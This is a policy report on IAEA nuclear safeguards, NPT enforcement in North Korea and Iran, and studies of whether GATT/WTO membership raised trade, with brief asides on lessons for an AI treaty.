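The IAEA had foreseen this possibility. In a 1983 booklet, it explained that safeguards should make secret diversion so risky that a government would prefer another route to a bomb, such as building a separate set of undeclared plants. Even if accounting for declared material worked perfectly, it could push a determined government towards the route the IAEA was least able to detect.

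The response took most of the 1990s. One new technique was *environmental sampling*, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the particles they pick up. An enrichment plant can hardly avoid releasing tiny particles of uranium, and the mix of isotopes in a particle shows how enriched it is. If a plant declares that it enriches only to 4 percent and the cloth picks up particles at 60 percent, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. Marvin Miller, a specialist whom Cochran quotes, wrote that confidence in detecting secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants had improved dramatically since inspectors began using the method in 1995.

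The technique has gaps. Miller noted that the safeguards of the time could not detect a declared plant making more low-enriched uranium than it reported. Sampling also doesn't help much if inspectors don't know where to sample. A plant with enough centrifuges to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year might occupy only 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. Its equipment runs under vacuum, so a leak mostly draws air in and lets very little uranium out.

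The *Additional Protocol* gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for plants like this. The Board approved the model text in 1997, after four years of work. Besides its stocks of nuclear material, a country that adopts the protocol must report on things such as uranium ore, related research and its plans for the nuclear industry. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. But adopting the protocol is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can refuse, although its refusal may attract attention.

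The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole instead of plant by plant. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how this now works. Analysts list the ways a country could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared plutonium, misusing an enrichment plant or building a secret one. They estimate how long each path would take, using a standard model of an undeclared plant that experts from member states helped to design. A path of two years or less counts as near term, one of two to five years as medium term, and a longer one as long term. Analysts give the most attention to short paths and those involving the most sensitive material. They then choose the inspections, satellite images and other checks that would reveal each step.

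For a country with an Additional Protocol, this work can lead to what the IAEA calls the *broader conclusion*, that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This covers undeclared as well as declared material. Without a protocol, the IAEA's conclusion covers only declared material.

### Are the detection goals too slow?

Cochran argues that IAEA safeguards cannot give timely warning even when they meet their own targets. The IAEA estimates that a prepared country needs 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, yet it allows itself a month to detect that the metal is missing. Cochran checks the 7-to-10-day estimate against the Hiroshima bomb, inferring from the dates of uranium shipments that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less.

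Even detection within a week would not satisfy him, because IAEA staff would still have to write a report, the Board would have to meet, and the Security Council would have to agree on a response before the country finished the bomb. In 2005 inspectors were also visiting less often than the goals implied, because of tight budgets and resistance from member countries.

Cochran therefore argues that, however good the inspections are, non-nuclear-weapon states should not have enrichment plants or reprocessing plants of any useful size, or a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This restriction would give inspectors more time, but it would conflict with how most countries read the right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV of the NPT.

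The IAEA replies that it has always described the goals as guidelines, which have to reflect policy and cost as well as physics. It also relies on deterrence, and discovering a diversion after a month could still bring a response before a government had built more than one or two weapons.

The conversion times assume that a country has already built secret workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the other parts of the bomb. If the IAEA has good grounds to think that no such workshops exist, the country would have to build them first, so a slower check would be enough. The agency therefore allows longer detection goals in countries for which it has drawn the broader conclusion, and can spend more of its effort on countries with shorter paths to a bomb.

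This reasoning is sound as long as the conclusion is correct. If a country has hidden its workshops well, the IAEA will have relaxed its checks on the declared material where it needed them most. Cochran thinks small enrichment plants are easy to hide. Iraq is a reason to take that seriously, although in 1991 the IAEA had neither the Additional Protocol nor routine environmental sampling.

Cochran is right on the narrower point about metal. By the IAEA's own estimates, a month is too long to be sure of catching a fully prepared country before it has the parts for a bomb. The goals make more sense as a deterrent than as a way to intercept every diversion. They don't help when inspectors cannot get in, as has happened in Iran since 2025.

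### How long the system took to build

Inspections under the IAEA's own system began 17 years after governments first proposed international safeguards. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how political differences prevented agreement on an international body in 1946. In the meantime, countries that exported reactors and uranium required buyers to promise peaceful use, and some sent inspectors to check. These inspectors worked out how to keep accounts of nuclear material and verify them with samples, and the IAEA later adopted their methods and took over many of their inspections.

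| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada call for safeguards on atomic energy |
| 1957 | The IAEA comes into being |
| 1959 | The IAEA adopts its first safeguards procedures, for one research reactor in Japan |
| 1961–1962 | The Board approves a system for small reactors, and the first inspection under it takes place in Norway |
| 1965–1968 | The IAEA extends the system to large reactors, then to reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants |
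| 1970–1972 | The NPT comes into force, and the IAEA prepares INFCIRC/153 |
| 1975–1976 | West Germany, Italy and other Western European countries ratify the NPT, followed by Japan |
| 1977 | Advisers propose the significant quantities and detection goals |
| 1991 | Inspectors discover Iraq's secret programme |
| 1995 | Environmental sampling begins at enrichment plants |
| 1997 | The Board approves the model Additional Protocol |
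| 2013–2014 | The IAEA explains its whole-country approach to the Board |
| 2024 | The IAEA completes its current procedure for analysing paths to a bomb |

Writing the model agreement was one of the quicker steps because the IAEA could draw on a decade of experience with the earlier system. Bringing in the countries with large nuclear industries took longer, as did training inspectors for a profession that had hardly existed. The largest revision came only after a failure and is still unfinished. By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied its current procedure to 45 countries, all of which already had the broader conclusion.

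### Coverage and cost today

According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. Three non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT still had no comprehensive agreement, although the treaty has required one for more than half a century. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force.

The broader conclusion is much less common. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that the IAEA reached it for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements. In mid-2025, 13 states with very little nuclear material still had an outdated protocol that exempts them from most reporting and inspection. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about these states.

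In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its staff maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples. They also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can show construction at undeclared sites.

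Verification costs little by the standards of national defence. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*, the Spanish edition of its programme and budget, puts the whole agency's regular operating budget at 436.1 million euros. If verification still takes about 39 percent of that, as it did in 2020, it costs about 170 million euros.

Members still owed 124.2 million euros in regular contributions when the IAEA closed its accounts for 2025, nearly a third of the year's total, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. The nuclear-news article *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) attributes the shortfall to late payment by the United States and China, which together account for 45 percent of the budget. In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless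 it received significant payments soon.

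## Why did states accept the nuclear bargain, and what happens when one breaks it?

Inspectors can work only in countries that have agreed to admit them, and others must act on what they find. Most governments agreed because they expected to be safer, or better supplied, inside the NPT than outside it.

Whether a state could safely forgo nuclear weapons depended partly on its neighbours. Argentina and Brazil both ran uninspected enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and each worried about the other's. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both countries, and they joined the NPT later in the decade. Regional treaties offered similar reassurance. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Allies of the United States also had to consider whether pursuing nuclear weapons would put its protection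 at risk, as South Korea did in 1976.

Members also expected help with civilian nuclear power, which Article IV promised. But in the treaty's early years, a country could often buy a reactor without joining. The exporter required inspection of the reactor it sold, but the buyer could still run an uninspected plant of its own. Exporters took more than 20 years to close this gap.

### Exports only to countries that accept inspection

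Article III.2 of the NPT makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards, but it doesn't list the equipment it covers. In 1971 a group of exporting countries began meeting under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to draw up a list. This group, the Zangger Committee, published the list in 1974. People call it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for IAEA safeguards.

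India tested its first nuclear device that same year, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test worried exporters, and some important ones, such as France, were not in the NPT. The exporters formed a wider body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France. Its guidelines asked members to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

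The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led the group to tighten its rules in 1992. It added a list of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also help make a bomb. It also made most nuclear exports conditional on the buyer accepting inspection of all its nuclear material, including anything it had built itself. A non-nuclear-weapon state that stayed outside the NPT could now buy very little. (Governments that export advanced AI chips could set a similar condition.)

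The guidelines are voluntary, and each government enforces them through its own export laws. A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's enrichment programme, exploited the gaps by ordering parts from companies in several countries and selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Robichaud nevertheless judged in Asterisk that the controls had held up surprisingly well. They made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Many importing countries resented them, however, because a club of exporters was deciding how far importers could exercise the "inalienable right" in Article IV.

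### What the nuclear-weapon states promised in 1995

Under Article X, the parties had to decide after 25 years whether to extend the NPT indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let the non-nuclear-weapon states threaten, at each renewal, to let the treaty lapse if disarmament stalled. The United States and its allies campaigned for a permanent extension, and in May 1995 the parties agreed to one without a vote.

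The non-nuclear-weapon states obtained several promises in return. Negotiators would finish a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and begin negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. States would review progress every five years through a stronger process. The conference also adopted a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which mattered greatly to Arab governments because Israel had not joined the NPT.

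Governments have kept few of these promises. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force because it lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026). Governments have not negotiated the production ban or established the Middle East zone.

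The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their main source of leverage immediately, in exchange for actions that others were to take later. But there was a good argument for making the treaty permanent. If it might have expired in 2020, some governments would have spent the preceding years preparing, to their neighbours' notice, for its end.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

If inspectors find a serious problem in a country, the IAEA's Director General reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board votes on whether the country has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds non-compliance, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires it to call on the country to correct the problem. The Board must also report the non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the article sets no deadline for that report.

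The Board can impose few penalties itself. It can cut off the agency's technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend the country's privileges as a member. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. Either step needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from any of the five permanent members. These are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT, so each of them can block action against itself or a friendly country.

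The threat of a veto is often enough to keep the Security Council from acting. In 2011 the IAEA Board concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor, and it reported Syria to the Council. Russia and China had voted against reporting Syria, and the Council took no action.

This problem would be worse in an AI treaty. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, and both can veto Security Council resolutions, so a treaty that relied on the Council could not be enforced against either.

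### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA inspectors took samples, and the mix of isotopes showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites where it suspected waste was buried. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

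The Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, with one day of the three-month notice period left. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

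The deal kept the reactor shut for eight years. It collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.

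The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council again imposed no sanctions. It first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea had conducted five more tests by 2017. The Council tightened the sanctions several times, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

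Inspectors had detected the false declaration within months of their first visits, so the failure was in the response. North Korea's announced withdrawal also showed how little the exit clause requires. Other governments objected to North Korea's reasons and its calculation of the notice period, but they have never agreed on whether it has legally left, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes it.

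### Iran before the strikes

Iran has been an NPT member since 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed that it was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors then found nearly two decades of undeclared work. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. In this case the referral worked, and the Council, with Russian and Chinese support, passed six resolutions by 2010 that demanded a halt to enrichment and imposed sanctions.

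Iran kept enriching uranium, but the sanctions helped bring it to a deal in July 2015 with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to stockpile no more than 300 kg for 15 years. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the Council lifted its sanctions.

The negotiators found a way to keep a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a government in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. This worked only because all five permanent members had agreed to it in advance.

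President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and soon afterwards it began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, because Iran had failed for years to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the complaint procedure in the 2015 deal, and the six resolutions took effect again in September. Iran rejects them as illegitimate.

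### What inspectors can reach now

According to the IAEA Director General's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency stopped its inspections when the June 2025 attacks began, by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. It cancelled that agreement in November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

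The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect US–Iranian talks that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, attended as an adviser. The attacks killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum signed on 18 June was supposed to end the war and allow 60 days of negotiation, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). But on 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire void and American strikes resumed, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *伊朗尚未决定退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026).

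Since February, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and is among the least worrying sites in Iran. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi confirmed to the Board in November that there had been no other inspections in the last quarter.

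The greatest concern is Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the strikes began in 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. IAEA staff are supposed to check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and the agency cannot say where it is now. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

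No inspector has ever seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while the American president publicly threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and wants assurances that the IAEA will keep what it learns confidential. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Grossi replies that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, as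 he told the Security Council in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Fear of attack explains only part of Iran's conduct. The fear is reasonable, and detailed inspection reports could help someone choose targets. But the 2025 strikes left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities untouched, and inspectors have had no access since February to the ten of these outside Bushehr either. Most of the unanswered questions about undeclared material, and all of the 60 percent enriched uranium the IAEA is looking for, predate the first strikes.

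The IAEA Board has been slow to report Iran to the Security Council. Its June 2025 finding required a report, but the Board delayed it to give Iran time to cooperate. The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, still left the timing open. In September the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed sending the report, as they explained in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). A report would satisfy the Statute, but Russia or China could veto any new measure that followed.

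Iran remains a party to the NPT. In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, told Al Jazeera that a decision to leave would depend on American behaviour. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill the same month, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Vesti.az's *Багаи* reports that on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, confirmed that Iran was still a member and that the ministry had received no decision to leave. If Iran left, its duty to accept these inspections would end.

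Other governments may notice that North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in, has no known weapon and was bombed in two successive years. During the 2025 strikes, Grossi warned in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the conflict could cause the non-proliferation regime to collapse. That has not happened, and most members have no enrichment plants that might be attacked. The contrast matters mainly to the few governments that could build a weapon and have a powerful enemy.

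### The complaint of inequality

Non-nuclear-weapon states have complained since the 1960s that the NPT requires far more of them than of the nuclear-weapon states. They must accept inspectors and can face sanctions, while the nuclear-weapon states have a duty to negotiate disarmament that nobody can enforce.

The nuclear-weapon states can cite large reductions. The United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War, by Robichaud's figure, and all nine nuclear-armed countries together have roughly 12,000 today. But most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Perry World House, a research centre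 at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the lack of a successor mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

India's treatment is a separate grievance. The 1992 supplier rules should have kept India out of the nuclear market, since it had weapons and had never joined the NPT. In 2008, under heavy American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it. India put its civilian reactors under inspection, but not its military reactors or its weapons. Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more reactors under safeguards and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not spread the technology. But members of the treaty had given up the right to nuclear weapons partly to get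 this trade, and India now had both the trade and the weapons. Pakistan has since asked for the same terms.

It is hard to show that slow disarmament has caused any country to build a bomb. North Korea and Iran had more pressing reasons, including fear of the United States. Slow disarmament has more clearly made it harder to tighten the treaty's rules. Brazil, for example, has refused to adopt the Additional Protocol, citing the lack of progress on disarmament. In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear-weapon states negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined it.

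### Three failed review conferences

The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station.

The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May after four weeks. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. He dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue",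 which is weaker than the duty to negotiate that Article VI has contained since 1968. According to the United Nations record, it also omitted an earlier statement that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

The talks ended in a dispute over one sentence: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Article II already forbids this to Iran and every other non-nuclear-weapon state, so the sentence would have added little to the law. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and never submitted the document for adoption.

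Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, responded to the pessimism by pointing out that the treaty's obligations remain in force. She is right about the law, since Article VIII provides for review conferences but does not require them to agree on a document. Only four of the eleven conferences have produced an agreed review, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, and the treaty remained in force after the other seven. A review conference was also never likely to settle the Iranian dispute. Kimball made that point in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), arguing that the dispute needs sustained diplomacy outside the UN.

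Three failures in a row could still weaken governments' commitment to the regime, if Kaplow is right that they are more willing to join and comply when it looks effective. Viet himself called the third "disastrous for this regime". These documents are also the main way for NPT members to agree on new problems, because the treaty is almost impossible to amend. An early draft in 2026 referred to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the negotiators removed the reference before the talks collapsed.

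## Have the WTO agreements increased trade, and through which rules?

Researchers have much more data on this question than on the NPT's effects. Only a few dozen countries have considered building a nuclear weapon, while customs offices record trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year. World trade has grown nearly 50-fold over the eight decades of the GATT and the WTO, according to Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10* (2026). But economies also grew and shipping became cheaper, so we can't tell from the total how much of the growth the agreements caused. Economists have argued about that for more than 20 years, and their estimates range from no effect to well over a doubling of trade between members.

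Nearly all of these estimates come from *gravity models*, named after Newton's law of gravity. Two countries tend to trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. Economists add other factors, such as a shared language or border, and use past trade to estimate how much each factor matters. They can then predict how much a pair of countries would normally trade. If pairs of members consistently trade more than the model predicts, the extra trade is the estimated effect of membership.

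### A missing effect

The first comprehensive study, Rose's *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (2003), found almost no effect. It applied a standard gravity model to trade among 178 countries and territories from 1948 to 1999. Two members traded about three and a half times as much as two outsiders before any adjustment for size and distance. After the adjustment, the main estimate was that members traded about 4 percent less than outsiders, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The largest of the four benchmark estimates was that members traded 16 percent more.

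The method could detect an effect, since in the same data another trade policy, the lower tariffs that rich countries offer to poor ones, was associated with roughly a doubling of trade. Rose still warned readers not to conclude that the agreements had failed to increase trade, and called the result "an interesting mystery".

One possible solution was that many of the countries and territories counted as outsiders had rights and duties under the GATT. Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, searched the GATT's archives to find out which ones did. Most colonial powers had applied the agreement to their colonies. When colonies became independent, they could go on giving and receiving GATT treatment for years without formally joining. Japan and several other countries also took part provisionally before they became members.

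Suppose the agreement raises trade by 40 percent, so that pairs of members trade 140 units and pairs of non-members that don't follow the rules trade 100. If six of ten non-member pairs do follow the rules and also trade 140, the average for the ten is 124. A researcher comparing members with non-members would then estimate that membership raises trade by only 13 percent.

Using data from 1946 to 2004, Goldstein and colleagues first counted only formal members and, like Rose, found little. When they counted everyone who took part, trade between two participants was about 43 percent higher than between two true outsiders. The effect was largest at the start, at 136 percent in the GATT's first two years, and fell to around 10 percent after 1994. By then so few countries remained outside that the last figure is unreliable. (The studies of the NPT have the same difficulty with the years after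 nearly every country had joined.)

Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei, in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (2007), argued that an average over all members hides the effect, because members had made very different commitments. They found that membership raised trade by about 65 percent for rich countries and 32 percent for developing countries that joined after 1995. Developing countries that had joined earlier, under the GATT, saw no gain. Trade in farm goods and textiles, which rich countries had largely kept out of the negotiations, did not gain either. The Economist (2005) quoted Rose's summary, "if you ignore its many failures, the GATT/WTO has been successful," and thought the two sides disagreed less than it seemed.

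### Adding sales at home

Some of the largest estimates come from comparing a country's foreign trade with its domestic sales. Suppose a country sells 80 units at home and 10 to each of two foreign partners, only one of which is in the WTO. The country then joins, publishes its trade rules and makes its tariffs predictable for everyone. Its firms now sell 60 units at home and 20 to each partner. Trade with both partners has doubled, so a study that compares only those two finds no effect.

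*On the Effects of GATT/WTO Membership on Trade* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) therefore added domestic sales to the comparison, using manufacturing data for 178 trading partners from 1980 to 2016. It estimated that membership raised trade between members by 171 percent and trade between members and non-members by 88 percent. With domestic sales removed and the rest of the method unchanged, the estimated effect on trade between members became negative. In the published version, *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (2025), the estimates are 140 and 72 percent.

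The results therefore depend heavily on this choice. Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, used similarly modern methods on more than 200 countries and territories, but lacked the data to include domestic sales. They found no positive effect, even when they counted the non-member participants that Goldstein and colleagues identified.

Including domestic sales makes sense because the WTO's rules apply to a member's trade with the whole world. But it also makes the effect of membership harder to isolate, because governments often join as part of wider reforms, such as privatisation or new ports, that also shift sales from the home market to foreign ones. Larch and colleagues allow for worldwide trends and for differences in income and political institutions, but they can't fully separate membership from everything else a government did at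 the time. Two of the four authors work at the WTO.

Other approaches also tend to find a positive effect. Chang and Lee (2007), in *The WTO Trade Effect*, matched similar pairs of countries, much as Fuhrmann and Lupu did for the NPT, and found, contrary to Rose, that membership increased trade. Campos, Larch and colleagues (2024), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. The average estimate was a 23 percent increase in trade between members, or about 50 percent after adjusting for differences in how the studies were done. Their own estimates were between 38 and 54 percent. The effect on services was only a third to a half of the effect on farm and manufactured goods, which suggests that similar rules may do less for trade that depends on data.

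The evidence seems to best support an increase in trade of between a quarter and a half. The WTO prefers a higher number. Its chief economist, Robert Staiger, cited the 140 percent estimate when he presented the organisation's annual report in September 2026, according to *WTO报告推演三种未来情景* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### What a tariff ceiling is worth

In its early years, the GATT was mainly a way of "reducing and binding tariffs on manufactured goods" (WTO, *World Trade Report 2007*). The bindings may have been just as important as the reductions.

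Suppose a country has promised to charge a tariff of no more than 10 percent on bicycles and actually charges 4 percent. A foreign manufacturer can make and ship a bicycle for $200, and customers will pay $230.

| Duty on the $200 bicycle | Duty paid | Manufacturer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (the applied tariff) | $8 | $22 |
| 10 percent (the bound tariff) | $20 | $10 |
| 20 percent (possible only without a binding) | $40 | A loss of $10 |

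To raise the tariff above 10 percent, the government must renegotiate the ceiling and offer its trading partners something in return. The manufacturer therefore knows it can still make a profit at the highest tariff allowed, and can build a factory on that basis. A ceiling of 50 percent, which some developing countries have, would give the manufacturer little protection.

China's entry into the WTO in December 2001 shows how much trade can increase when exporters are more certain about future tariffs. The United States had applied its normal tariff rates to Chinese goods since the 1980s, but Congress could have ended this at each annual renewal, which would have triggered much higher rates. Joining the WTO changed few of the tariffs Chinese goods faced, but it removed this threat. Larch and colleagues cite an estimate by Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão that the reduced uncertainty explains 22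 percent of the later growth in Chinese exports to the United States.

Joining did not usually bring tariffs down. The NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?* summarises Rose's work on trade policy, which found that the typical new member's average tariff was 12.5 percent before it joined and 13.1 percent afterwards. Many developing countries could join the GATT without opening their markets much. This fits Subramanian and Wei's finding that countries which committed to little also gained little.

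### One concession for everyone

Most-favoured-nation treatment extended each of these promises to all GATT members. A country could settle its bicycle tariff with the main exporter of bicycles, and the other members automatically got the same rate. If 100 countries had to negotiate separately with one another, they would need 4,950 agreements.

The rule also gives countries a reason to let others bargain and then benefit without offering anything themselves. Negotiators limited this by concentrating on products whose main exporters were taking part in the talks and offering something in return. This is another reason farm goods and textiles, the main exports of many poor countries, saw few concessions.

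Most members also give their normal tariff rates to non-members, although no WTO rule requires this. Rose suggested this as one reason for the missing effect, since non-members were getting much of the benefit. Larch and colleagues found large increases in trade with non-members, which supports this explanation.

### Watching without inspectors

The WTO requires members to notify one another of new subsidies, product standards and similar measures, instead of sending inspectors as the IAEA does. It also reviews each member's trade policy, every three years for the largest traders and less often for the rest. For each review, the government and the WTO's staff each write a report, other members question the government, and the WTO publishes the results. Staff also track new trade restrictions across all members.

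This works well for tariffs because a tariff is very hard to hide. The importer sees the amount on its customs bill, and a foreign supplier that loses sales has a strong reason to complain to its own government. A secret AI training run would not alert anyone in this way. Subsidies are harder to see than tariffs. A low-interest loan from a state bank may leave no trace that a foreign competitor can find, so other governments have to rely on notifications. But according to figures Staiger gave, only 59 percent of members submitted their compulsory subsidy notifications between 2015 and 2024, and 77 percent of those notifications were late.

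### The package of 1995

A government that would refuse a deal on one subject may accept it as part of a larger deal. Columbia Business School gives an example from Wei in which the United States wants its banks to expand in India, India wants to sell more farm products to the European Union, and the European Union wants to export manufactured goods and banking services to both the United States and India. No two of them may be able to reach a deal on their own, but all three can gain if they negotiate together.

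In the Uruguay Round, rich countries wanted rules on services and intellectual property. Roughly speaking, developing countries accepted these in exchange for limits on farm subsidies and an end, after ten years, to the quotas that rich countries had placed on their clothing and textiles. The package also raised the share of products with tariff bindings in developing countries from about a fifth to nearly three-quarters.

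Another reason for governments to sign was that they would lose existing benefits if they refused. Goldstein and colleagues note that the WTO ended former colonies' informal participation, so those countries had to join or lose their benefits. Some joined only because of that threat. Researchers can't estimate statistically how much the linkage itself added to trade, because the members all accepted the package at about the same time, so there is no comparable group that accepted only part of it.

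Critics argue that the agreements favored rich countries over poorer ones. Their main example is the agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which requires members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years, including on medicines. Many developing countries had not previously allowed patents on medicines, and their companies made cheap copies. These countries own few patents, so stronger protection mostly means paying more to foreign companies. The price of patented HIV drugs became a public scandal around 2000, because most of the Africans who needed the drugs could not afford them. Rich countries also kept most of their textile quotas until the deadline at the end of 2004.

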